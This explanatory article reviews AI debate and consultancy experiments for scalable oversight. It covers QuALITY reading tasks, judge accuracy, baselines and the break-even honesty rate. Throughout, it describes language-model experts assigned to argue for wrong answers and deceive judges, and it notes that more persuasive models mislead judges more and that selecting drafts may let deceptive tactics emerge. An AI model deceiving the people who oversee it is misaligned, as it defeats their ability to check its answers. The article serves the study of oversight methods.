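# How task format and baseline choice change the results of AI debate and consultancy studies

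## What are debate and consultancy, and what does judge accuracy measure?

AI safety researchers use debate and consultancy to test whether a weaker judge can get true answers from stronger experts who may not be telling the truth. In debate, two experts argue against each other before the judge, usually for opposing answers. In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The judge may be a person or a language model. The experts are usually language models, but some studies use skilled people. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final verdict matches the known correct answer.

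Debate and consultancy both belong to scalable oversight, which looks for ways a weaker supervisor can check or train a more capable AI system. Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. This works when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that when they cannot, it produces models that merely sound truthful. A supervisor who cannot check an answer directly may still be able to check an argument about it.

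### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game for training AI systems. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. That agent wins and the other loses. Over many rounds, each agent learns to win more often, much as Go programs improve by playing against themselves. After training, users need only the opening answer.

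Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply gives the judge a new fact, and the exchange follows a single line of dispute instead of listing everything relevant to holidays. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training should lead debaters to adopt it. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test case by case.

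They also gave a theoretical reason to hope that debate would work, based on computational complexity. Suppose the judge is a fast algorithm H that can make only small checks, and the question is q. Alone, H can settle questions that fast algorithms can solve. If one agent supplies a worked answer x, H can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once found. With a second agent, H can settle claims of the form "there is a statement x such that, whatever reply y the opponent makes, H(q, x, y) is true". Each further round adds another layer to the claims H can settle. With perfect players and enough rounds, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

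For example, if the question is how many primes there are below one billion, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob names a wrong half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about thirty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some simple arithmetic and test whether that number is prime.

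Irving and colleagues called these results only analogies and listed reasons to worry. One was that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a judge might believe a lie that fits their views, whatever the rebuttal. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a different problem in 2020, when they ran debates between people over physics puzzles. As Michael and colleagues recount, a dishonest debater could build an argument with many steps, and the honest debater could know it was wrong without being able to say which step failed.

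The 2018 paper's one finished experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two players, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image. Each claimed a digit, then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time from six random pixels, while the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time when the players chose the six pixels. The gain was this large partly because the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, so the judge compared only the two claimed digits. When the liar did not have to commit and the judge chose among all ten digits, the honest player won 74.4 percent of the time. That figure is the fairer one to compare with 59.4 percent, which also came from a choice among ten.

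This experiment departed from the proposal in ways that later studies kept. Irving and colleagues had stressed that no player in their game has to lie, but here they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie so that they could see whether honesty won. They also had no AI system that reasoned better than people about hard questions, so they gave the players information that the judge lacked, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

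Most experiments since then have prompted finished models to debate without training them on the outcome. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on debate outcomes, using mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge. The judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer than when no critic attacked the solutions. Studies without training use judge accuracy to estimate how often the judge's verdicts would reward the truth if they were used as the training reward.

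### Consultancy as the comparison

A debate score is hard to interpret without a baseline, so Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as one in 2023. The judge sees two candidate answers, and a single expert, the consultant, argues for one of them. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters pick that answer at random, so the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, and the judge knows this. The share of sessions in which the consultant argues for the correct answer is called the honesty rate. Michael and colleagues allowed the consultant 1,500 characters per turn and each debater 750, so that each round had the same amount of argument in both formats.

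Consultancy was meant as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person rates the output of one expert whose word may be worthless. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) extends the parallel to ordinary use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. The parallel is loose because a trained model may well be right more than half the time, while the consultant is wrong in half the sessions. Researchers dispute whether such a consultant is a fair baseline for debate.

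Michael and colleagues also changed the rules of debate. They assigned each debater an answer, so that one always argued for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. They let the judge question the debaters between turns. The 2018 proposal would have the judge vote against anyone caught lying, but they asked judges only which answer they thought was correct, because even a skilled honest debater sometimes misreads the source.

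### Long stories and a judge who has not read them

For questions, Michael and colleagues used QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test that has become the usual test bed. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it from texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Freelance writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, read a whole text and wrote ten questions on it with four options each. Five people then tried each question with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more seconds to answer. Another three to five people read the text with no time limit. They also reported whether the question had a single right answer, how much of the text they needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the best distractor.

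A question entered the HARD subset if most timed readers got it wrong but untimed readers could still agree on an answer. The subset contains 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. On a sample of these, the majority vote of new readers with no time limit was correct 89.1 percent of the time.

Michael and colleagues filtered the questions further, keeping only HARD questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that were about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright books. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) later used the same filters. Both studies then dropped two of the four options, leaving the correct answer and the best distractor. The experts read the story, and the judge sees only what they choose to reveal.

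Fiction matters here because the judge cannot already know the answer or work it out from general knowledge, whereas someone asked about Napoleon may remember the answer and ignore the experts. In 91 percent of debates in the 2023 study, judges gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent before reading any argument. Model judges may have seen the stories in training, since the stories are public, so Khan and colleagues also gave judges the question and options alone to check whether they already knew the answers.

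Khan and colleagues also recommended QuALITY because its long stories make models less likely to concede. Models trained to be honest often concede when told to defend a falsehood, which reveals the answer to the judge and inflates judge accuracy. A long story has enough ambiguous passages to make a good distractor look true.

### One question under three protocols

In an invented story, Varga, the doctor on a mining ship, smashes the only working radio, and the question is why. Option A is that the crew carries an infection and Varga wants to keep rescuers away. Option B is that Varga has sold the ship's position to a rival firm and wants to hide it. The story supports A, but an early scene shows Varga taking money from a stranger.

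In debate, the judge reads the question, both options and two opening arguments. The debater for A quotes a line from the ship's log in which Varga writes that nobody else must come. The debater for B quotes the scene with the money and calls the log entry a cover story. In the next round, the debater for A points out that Varga never expected anyone to read the entry. The judge never reads the story, but sees the best passage for each side and at least one attempt to explain a passage away.

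Assigned consultancy runs two separate sessions on the same question. In one, the consultant defends A and quotes the log, while in the other, the consultant defends B, cites the money and leaves out the log. If the judge in the second session asks whether anyone on board was ill, the consultant may reply that one miner had a cough. Nobody in that session has a reason to bring up the log, so the judge may not learn of it without asking further.

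In direct answering, the judge guesses from the question and the two options, without any expert's argument. Some studies also have the judge read the whole story alone, to estimate the best score any protocol could achieve.

Now suppose a study has 100 such questions, with invented results. Debate gives 100 verdicts; if 80 are right, judge accuracy is 80 percent. Consultancy gives 200. If the judge is right in 90 of the 100 sessions with a truthful consultant and in 50 of the 100 with an untruthful one, accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70 percent. Khan and colleagues define it in just this way, as the plain average of the two cases. For debate they pit copies of the same model against each other, so that a gap in skill does not decide the outcome. More generally, if h is the honesty rate,

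accuracy = h × (accuracy when the consultant is right) + (1 − h) × (accuracy when the consultant is wrong).

If a judge always believes the consultant, the judge will be right only when the consultant argues for the correct answer, so the judge's accuracy equals the honesty rate, h. When h is one half, the judge does no better than a coin flip.

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the judge was. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for probabilities and scored them on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who gives the correct answer 55 percent and one who gives it 99 percent count as equally accurate, but the second scores much higher under this rule. Errors in the answer key also limit accuracy. Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that a judge could reach at most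 about 92.5 percent, so a score in the high eighties is close to the maximum.

Several variants change who picks the answer or whether the two sides see each other's arguments. In open consultancy, the model defends the answer it chose itself, so a competent reader of the Varga story would nearly always argue for A. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added open debate, where one debater defends its own choice and the opponent takes the other option. In double consultancy, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions among the baselines in earlier work, two consultants argue their cases without seeing each other's, so the judge reads about both the log and the money but gets no rebuttals.

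*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) replaces the answer options with one solution written by a proposer. A critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. The 50 percent floor no longer applies, because a judge who accepts everything scores the share of the proposer's solutions that are correct.

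### Hidden text and visible information

QuALITY debates are hidden-text tasks, meaning the experts can read a source that the judge cannot see. In a visible-information task, the judge sees everything the experts see and differs only in being less capable, as when a weak model judges strong models arguing over a mathematics problem. The 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues covered both kinds, using reading tasks for the first and mathematics, logic, science and image questions for the second.

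Hiding the text from the judge creates a clean gap in knowledge between the judge and the experts. The judge has to rely on the experts, and even the strongest available model can serve as judge because it hasn't read the story. But this gap is artificial. An AI system that surpasses its supervisors will probably do so in reasoning and knowledge across many fields, and a supervisor who can see the whole problem may still be unable to follow it. Elasky and colleagues also point out that a judge who can see the problem has to verify or falsify an answer, while a judge in a hidden-text task has to recover evidence. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other.

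Direct answering also measures different things in the two settings. A judge who can't see the story is close to guessing, so almost any honest argument should improve on direct answering. When everything is visible, direct answering measures the judge's own competence, which may be high enough for the judge to ignore the experts and still do well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by recording each judge's answer before and after the debate, so the baseline is what the same judges believed at the start. The experts were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no private text, and they argued about little-known scientific and technical developments before lay people and weaker models.

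### The choices every study makes

Before collecting any data, the designers of such a study have to settle at least these points.

- Fixed options or free-form answers, which the model writes itself: a mistake that a model arrives at unprompted may be harder to expose than a wrong option that someone else supplied.
- The number of options: a guess is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four, and each added distractor gives the judge another way to go wrong.
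- The honesty rate: a judge who leans towards the only case on offer will score higher as the consultant is right more often, without judging any better.
- The comparison baseline: consultancy takes away the opponent, double consultancy takes away only the rebuttals and direct answering takes away all argument, so debate's lead over each is a different quantity.
- Checked or unchecked quotes: a verified quote, one that software has confirmed to appear word for word in the hidden text, gives the judge a fact that no expert can forge, so some of the score may come from the evidence and not from the arguing.

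## Why did the first studies find no benefit from debate and later ones find one?

Two studies from 2022 found that people answered QuALITY questions no better with debate-style arguments than without them. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 used the same dataset and reported gains. The most visible difference is that the later judges could not read the story. The later studies also changed who argued and for how long. They used different baselines too, comparing debate judges with judges who heard one side or nothing, whereas the 2022 baseline was a judge who had the evidence but no arguments.

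### Arguments alongside the open story, 2022

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debate with one argument per side and no replies. They hired 14 experienced writers to read each story in full and argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters. The writers also picked one to three snippets from the story as evidence. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer as for a right one because wrong answers are harder to defend.

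The judges were 194 crowdworkers. Each had 90 seconds with the whole story on screen, far too little time to read its roughly 5,000 words. In some tasks they saw only the story. In others they also saw the snippets for both answers and could click on a snippet to jump to its place in the text. In the rest they saw the story, the snippets and the arguments.

Snippets improved judges' accuracy, but adding arguments to them did not improve it further. On about half the questions, the wrong option had fooled hurried readers and had also struck careful readers as the best distractor. On these questions, judges scored 68.0 percent with the story alone, 73.3 percent with snippets and 71.7 percent with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. Whether the study shows a benefit therefore depends on the baseline. Judges who saw both snippets and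 arguments scored 3.7 points higher than those with the story alone, but 1.6 points lower than those with the story and snippets. Parrish and colleagues wanted to know what the arguments themselves added, so the second comparison is the right one.

The judges may not have read the arguments closely. Adding arguments to the snippets raised the median time per question only from 54 to 57 seconds, although reading two full-length arguments (about 170 words) takes more than half a minute. Many judges must have skimmed them, or read them instead of the story. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. More time would probably not have helped much, since limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave similar accuracy in pilot rounds. The researchers suspected instead that the arguments didn't help because the writers had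 worked independently, so neither rebutted the other's argument.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired professional writers to attack the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain. For comparison, the judges answered other questions with only the story and snippets.

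With arguments, judges were right 72.8 percent of the time after the openings and 72.2 percent after the counter-arguments. Without arguments, they were right 74.8 percent of the time at both points. Judges were also wrong slightly more often with arguments, about 20 percent of the time against 17 without, and abstained on the rest. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75 percent sure. Judges abstained more, and the arguments no longer raised the share of wrong answers. The arguments had no statistically reliable effect under either payment scheme.

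Bad writing does not seem to explain the lack of benefit. When the researchers graded a sample, the arguments and counter-arguments averaged more than 7 out of 10, and at least 85 percent of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they attacked. But the exchange ended with the counter-arguments, so a writer who misrepresented the story in one knew that nobody would reply.

### A judge who cannot see the story, 2023

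Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) reported experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which the judge was now a language model and had no access to the story. The debaters were versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 model. They could quote as much of the story as they liked, and software marked each quote as verified or unverified. There was still no rebuttal, because each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. Anthropic chose this format after models in its earlier attempts failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds.

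Radhakrishnan then trained the debater with a reward that rose with the judge's preference for its answer, and trained the judge on the correct answers. On 500 questions held out from training, judge accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge that saw only the question and the two options stayed at about 67 percent, even after training on the same questions as the debate judge, so debate's lead over direct answering grew from about 6 points to about 11.

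A score of 67 percent is high for a judge that should be guessing between two options. The wording of the options may have given clues, or the model may have seen the stories in training. More importantly, the experiment had no consultancy condition and no quotes-only condition, so the gain over direct answering could have come from the quotes, with the arguments adding little, much as in 2022. The result does show that a single round without rebuttals can help a judge that would otherwise have no evidence.

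### Skilled people who had to defend their claims, 2023

Michael and colleagues worked at New York University, as most of the 2022 researchers had, and they changed more of the design. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The same people served as experts and judges. In debate, both experts wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's and then took turns. The judge decided after each round whether to stop, so a debater who made a false claim never knew whether the opponent would get another chance to rebut it.

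The team collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. Human experts argued in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took the experts' place in another 87 debates and 76 consultancies. With human experts, judge accuracy was 84 percent in debate and 74 percent in consultancy (p = 0.04, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if the formats were equally good). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

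Debate's lead disappeared when GPT-4 served as the expert. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies. Michael and colleagues attribute this mostly to GPT-4 arguing poorly. It quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human experts, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3 percent for people. It also defended wrong answers badly, which made its consultancies easier to judge. However, the sample was only 87 debates and 76 consultancies, so the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points either way, and the data are also consistent with a ten-point lead for debate.

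The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In 52 percent of the misjudged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Debate has no equivalent of this error, since the opponent has every reason to present whatever the dishonest debater leaves out. In the misjudged debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater did not present important evidence when it was needed (46 percent), followed by the judge missing a clear argument (38 percent). In a quarter of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other.

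Michael and colleagues predicted from this that debate's lead should grow as AI systems improve. More skilled debaters should make fewer of the mistakes that cause honest debaters to lose, while more skilled consultants should get better at hiding evidence. The reasoning is sensible, but it is based on about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, so the 52 percent represents about 13 sessions.

The researchers acknowledged a weakness in their comparison. They collected data from February to August 2023, but did not develop the consultancy baseline until June or add GPT-4 to their platform until July, and the participants changed over those months. The researchers attributed these problems to "practical limits on engineering capacity, annotator availability, and researcher foresight".

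The human debates and consultancies came partly from different people at different times. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants had plenty of practice with debate but were still learning how to question a consultant. Their inexperience with consultancy could have lowered its score, but their general practice at judging could equally have raised it. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between judges, and the gap between the formats remained significant, though barely (p = 0.0487). The model did not account for how much practice judges had had by the time of each session.

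### Persuasive models, 2024

Khan and colleagues found a benefit from debate using models as the experts. Their main debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model without access to the story picked the draft most likely to persuade a judge. Every session lasted three rounds, and consultants again had a limit of 300 words per argument, twice the debaters' 150. Unlike the 2023 team, Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy side by side in the final test, in which 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

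Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. Model judges reached 76 percent with debate and 54 percent with consultancy. With direct answering, humans reached 60 percent and models 48 percent, though the human figure came from a separate batch of 24 questions that the team ran three weeks later.

Debate led consultancy by 10 points with human judges and by 22 with model judges. Much of the larger gap came from the model judge's poor accuracy with consultants. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge sided with the consultant about 90 percent of the time, which keeps accuracy close to one half.

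The errors followed the same pattern as in 2023, although the experts and judges were different. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong human verdicts. In 74 percent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge did not get the key evidence from the consultant, and in 67 percent of the debates that did, the debater arguing for the correct answer used the evidence poorly. This pattern is probably the best-supported explanation in these papers for why debate beats assigned consultancy when the text is hidden from the judge.

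It is less clear why debates between models helped in this study and not in the previous one. Picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts wasn't necessary for debate to help, because debate also beat consultancy in Khan and colleagues' first pilot, which used GPT-4 with the same 32,000-token window as in the 2023 study and didn't select among drafts. Debate also won in every other pilot that compared the two. The remaining possible explanations are the prompts, the fixed length, the judges and chance. Debater skill does seem to matter somewhat, since human judges were less accurate when the weaker models Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 debated.

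### Which change made the difference?

The table compares the five designs. All of them reduced the four QuALITY answer options to two, so the number of options cannot explain why the results differ.

| Study | Experts | Turns | Judge asks questions | Options | Story and quotes | Baseline | Headline judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Hired writers | 1 | No | 2 | Story open for 90 seconds, with snippets | Story alone; story with snippets | 71.7% with arguments, 73.3% with snippets only (about half the questions) |
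| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Hired writers | 2 | No | 2 | Story open for 5 minutes, with snippets | Story with snippets | 72.2% with arguments, 74.8% without |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | 1 | No | 2 | Story hidden, quotes checked | Direct answering | 77.7% debate, 67.0% direct answering |
| Michael and colleagues | People or GPT-4 | Judge decides | Yes | 2 | Story hidden, quotes checked | Assigned consultancy | People: 84% debate, 74% consultancy. GPT-4: 78% and 80% |
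| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | In some versions | 2 | Story hidden, quotes checked | Assigned consultancy; direct answering | Human judges: 88% debate, 78% consultancy. Model judges: 76% and 54% |

Michael and colleagues offered three reasons why they found a benefit and the 2022 studies did not. Their debaters had to be ready for another round, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not skim the story. Later experiments allow a rough check on each.

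Questions from the judge look like the weakest of the three. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether they could comment after each round of a debate or only read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, since questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

Extra rounds do not seem decisive either. Khan and colleagues varied the length from one round to six, and model judges did best on debates of one or two rounds. Consultancy improved with more rounds, perhaps because further questions made the judge less trusting. A study's choice of length can therefore change debate's lead over consultancy even if debate itself gets no better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen and colleagues, 2024) trained separate models for one-turn and two-turn debates and found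 judges equally accurate on both. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates about code and logic puzzles and saw no measurable change. However, all of this evidence comes from model judges, while the 2022 judges were people. People may make better use of a rebuttal than models do, and those in the 2023 study often went wrong by stopping before they had read one.

The remaining possible explanation is that the later studies hid the story from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates without full access to information failed to help judges on QuALITY, while debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Hiding the story could plausibly matter because a judge with a searchable story and a few good snippets can look for the answer directly and has little reason to trust an advocate who may be lying, whereas a judge without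 the story has only the advocates to rely on. Khan and colleagues also found that debates between GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on general-knowledge questions where nothing was hidden. But those were different questions, and the models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. None of the five studies ran the same QuALITY debates both with and without giving the judge the story, which would settle the question.

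Even that experiment would not address the change of baseline. In the 2022 studies, the control group had the evidence that both sides had selected, so the studies measured what arguments add to evidence. Michael and colleagues measured what a second expert adds to a first. They had no condition in which the judge read both sides' quotes without the arguments, and the 2022 studies had no consultant. A judge could do better with two advocates than with one and still do no better than with two sets of quotes. Khan and colleagues' test of quotes without arguments, on model judges, suggests that this is roughly what happens. If so, the later studies answered a different question and did not overturn the 2022 result.

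The studies also differed in how they selected questions, how they paid and trained judges, and how good the experts were. Elasky and colleagues decline to reconcile the wider debate literature for similar reasons, and the same caution applies to comparisons among the QuALITY studies. These five papers alone can't show how much any one change contributed to the shift.

More recent work suggests that people can gain from debate even when no story is hidden from the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1 percent of the time after debate and 60.0 percent after consultancy. Carro and colleagues, whose debaters had no private text, found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left it at about 50. Both studies again compared debate with consultancy, so neither tests the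 2022 finding that arguments add nothing once the judge has the evidence.

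## How much of debate's lead depends on the consultant being wrong half the time?

With human judges, debate beat assigned consultancy by about ten points in studies from 2023, 2024 and 2025. In all three, the consultant argued for the wrong answer in about half the sessions, whereas a capable model answering an ordinary question is usually right far more often. A more truthful consultant would normally raise consultancy's score but not debate's, because a debate always has one debater on each side. Some of debate's lead therefore comes from how often the experimenters had the consultant argue for the wrong answer. Readers can calculate how much if a study reports judge accuracy separately for truthful and untruthful consultants.

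### Why researchers settled on one half

Michael and colleagues instructed the consultant to deceive in half the sessions, partly because they meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF. Deception that arises through training may be occasional and hard to spot, and assigning it deliberately makes it easier to observe.

Having the consultant be right half the time was also meant to make the comparison fair. A debate judge starts with no reason to favour either debater, and at that rate a consultancy judge starts with no reason to accept or reject the consultant's answer.

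*Confirmation bias* adds a statistical reason for an even split, which gives a study equal power to detect differences when the expert is right and when the expert is wrong. If consultants were honest 90 percent of the time, only ten sessions in a hundred would have an untruthful consultant, and those sessions matter most for oversight.

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues found that debate outperformed consultancy on every type of task, but they conceded that consultancy was probably easy to beat because the consultant was wrong half the time. When their model could choose which answer to defend, it chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore reports that debate's lead holds when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

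Making the consultant wrong half the time is a sensible way to test whether a judge can tell truthful consultants from untruthful ones, but it gives a poor estimate of how much a person loses by relying on a single adviser, because that loss depends on how often the adviser is wrong.

### The break-even honesty rate

Accuracy in consultancy is, as before, a weighted average of the judge's accuracy with truthful and untruthful consultants. With h for the honesty rate, a_c for accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer and a_w for accuracy when the consultant argues for a wrong one,

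A(h) = h·a_c + (1 − h)·a_w = a_w + h·(a_c − a_w).

On a graph, this is a straight line that starts at a_w when the consultant always misleads and ends at a_c when the consultant never does. Debate accuracy, D, is a flat line on the same graph. The two lines cross where A(h) = D, which gives the break-even honesty rate

h* = (D − a_w) / (a_c − a_w).

In the invented example of the mining ship, the judge was right in 90 of 100 sessions with a truthful consultant, in 50 of 100 with an untruthful one, and in 80 of 100 debates. Consultancy matches debate's accuracy if the consultant is truthful in 75% of sessions, a break-even rate calculated as (80 − 50) / (90 − 50). Debate is more accurate only if the consultant is truthful less often than that.

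There are two exceptions. If D is higher than both a_c and a_w, debate wins at every honesty rate. If judges do better with untruthful consultants than with truthful ones, the line slopes downwards, so consultancy wins below the break-even rate instead of above it.

### People and GPT-4 as consultants

In the 2023 study, untruthful human consultants deceived judges 40 percent of the time, so a_w was 60 percent. Since average accuracy in consultancy was 74 percent, a_c must have been about 88 percent. Debate accuracy was 84 percent, so the break-even rate is (84 − 60) / (88 − 60), or about 0.86, which means a human consultant would have had to be truthful in about six of every seven sessions for consultancy to match debate.

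This estimate is imprecise because there were only 96 consultancies, about 48 of each kind. If judges had been right in two fewer sessions with truthful consultants, a_c would have been 84 percent and debate would have won or tied at every honesty rate. A rough 95 percent interval for the break-even rate runs from about 0.5 to beyond 1. It seems that debate would keep its lead over skilled human consultants if they were honest moderately more often, but there is too little data to tell at what honesty rate it would lose that lead.

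With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 74 percent of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 87 percent when it argued for a wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches the model in a clumsy lie, or gets it to make a good case for the other side, has strong evidence that its assigned answer is wrong. When the consultant is truthful, the judge gets no such evidence and may remain doubtful. Debate accuracy was 78 percent, so consultancy would match it if the consultant argued for the correct answer (78 − 87) / (74 − 87), or about 69 percent, of the time. Consultancy leads below that rate and debate leads above it.

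So the even split helped consultancy in the GPT-4 sessions rather than handicapping it, because the consultant lied badly in half of them. However, the 13-point gap between truthful and untruthful sessions could be due to chance, since there were only 76 consultancies in total. The gap also reflects how poorly a 2023 model argued for falsehoods, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### A judge who nearly always agrees

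Khan and colleagues reported the largest gap, with their model judge scoring 76 percent in debate and 54 percent in consultancy. When consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, any judge who doesn't distinguish between truthful and untruthful consultants will score about one half, however trusting or suspicious that judge is. The 54 percent score therefore doesn't show that the consultants' arguments left the judge guessing.

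Suppose a judge sides with the consultant in a fixed share r of sessions, whatever the consultant argues. The judge is then right with truthful consultants at the rate r and with untruthful ones at the rate 1 − r. When h is one half,

A(0.5) = ½·r + ½·(1 − r) = ½.

When the consultant is wrong half the time, a judge who agrees equally often with truthful and untruthful consultants scores 50 percent, whether that rate of agreement is 10, 50 or 90 percent. A judge beats 50 percent only by agreeing with truthful consultants more often than with untruthful ones, and the margin is half the difference between the two rates.

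A score of 54 percent therefore means that the judge agreed with truthful consultants only 8 percentage points more often than with untruthful ones. Julian Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time, so the two rates of agreement must have been roughly 94 and 86 percent. This means the judge was right about 94 percent of the time with truthful consultants and about 14 percent of the time with untruthful ones.

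Those estimates put the break-even rate near 0.78. If the consultant had been truthful in 90 percent of sessions, the same credulous judge would have scored about 86 percent, beating debate by 10 points without being any better at spotting lies. Debate did lead by 22 points, but much of that lead comes from pairing a judge who believes the consultant almost every time with a consultant who is wrong half the time.

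Majority voting gives some support to this account. When Khan and colleagues had the model judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 points. The same method lowered accuracy in consultancy by up to half a point. Voting cancels random errors but can't correct a judge's consistent bias. With human judges, pooling several people's verdicts raised accuracy in both debate and consultancy, which suggests that people's mistakes about consultants varied more from one judge to the next. Consistent with this, the 21 human judges' accuracy varied widely with untruthful consultants and much less with truthful ones.

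In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, people's accuracy stayed at about 50 percent after consultancy. An average near 50 percent is hard to interpret because it would be about the same whether the consultants persuaded hardly anyone or persuaded many people of true and false statements alike.

In the same study, a more knowledgeable judge was less vulnerable to a wrong consultant, so debate had much less to add. Claude Sonnet 4, given no instructions about what to believe, was right on 84 percent of questions before consultancy and 77 percent afterwards. Even if it was right in every session with a truthful consultant, it must have been right in at least 53 percent of those with an untruthful one. Its accuracy after debate was 79 percent, and the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant.

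### More persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Having more drafts of each argument to pick from made consultants on both sides more persuasive, but it helped untruthful consultants more. The researchers attribute this to training on human approval, which had already made the models good at defending correct answers, leaving more room to improve at defending wrong ones. Picking among drafts may also have allowed deceptive tactics to emerge.

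Human judges' accuracy also differed less between truthful and untruthful sessions when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 replaced the stronger GPT-4-Turbo as consultants. In the 2023 study, skilled people defending a wrong answer deceived judges in 40 percent of sessions, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4.

Part of the downward trend is arithmetic, though. The researchers measured persuasiveness by the win rate W, the share of sessions in which the judge chose the consultant's answer. With an even split,

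W = ½·a_c + ½·(1 − a_w), so A(0.5) + W = a_c + ½.

If judges already believe truthful consultants nearly all the time, a_c can barely rise. Any further gain in win rate must then come from untruthful sessions, and each point gained that way lowers accuracy by a point. A consultant who wins every time leaves the judge at exactly 50 percent accuracy. Khan and colleagues added that endpoint to their data when drawing the trend line. The endpoint is correct, but it was deduced rather than observed, so the slope of the line is partly fixed in advance. Debate has no equivalent constraint, because a debater arguing against a copy of itself must win half the time overall.

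Whether better arguments raise or lower overall accuracy also depends on the honesty rate. Suppose they raise accuracy by 2 points when the consultant is truthful and lower it by 8 when the consultant is untruthful. At an honesty rate of 0.5, overall accuracy falls by 3 points. At 0.8 the two effects cancel, and at 0.9 accuracy rises by 1 point even though the judge has become easier to fool.

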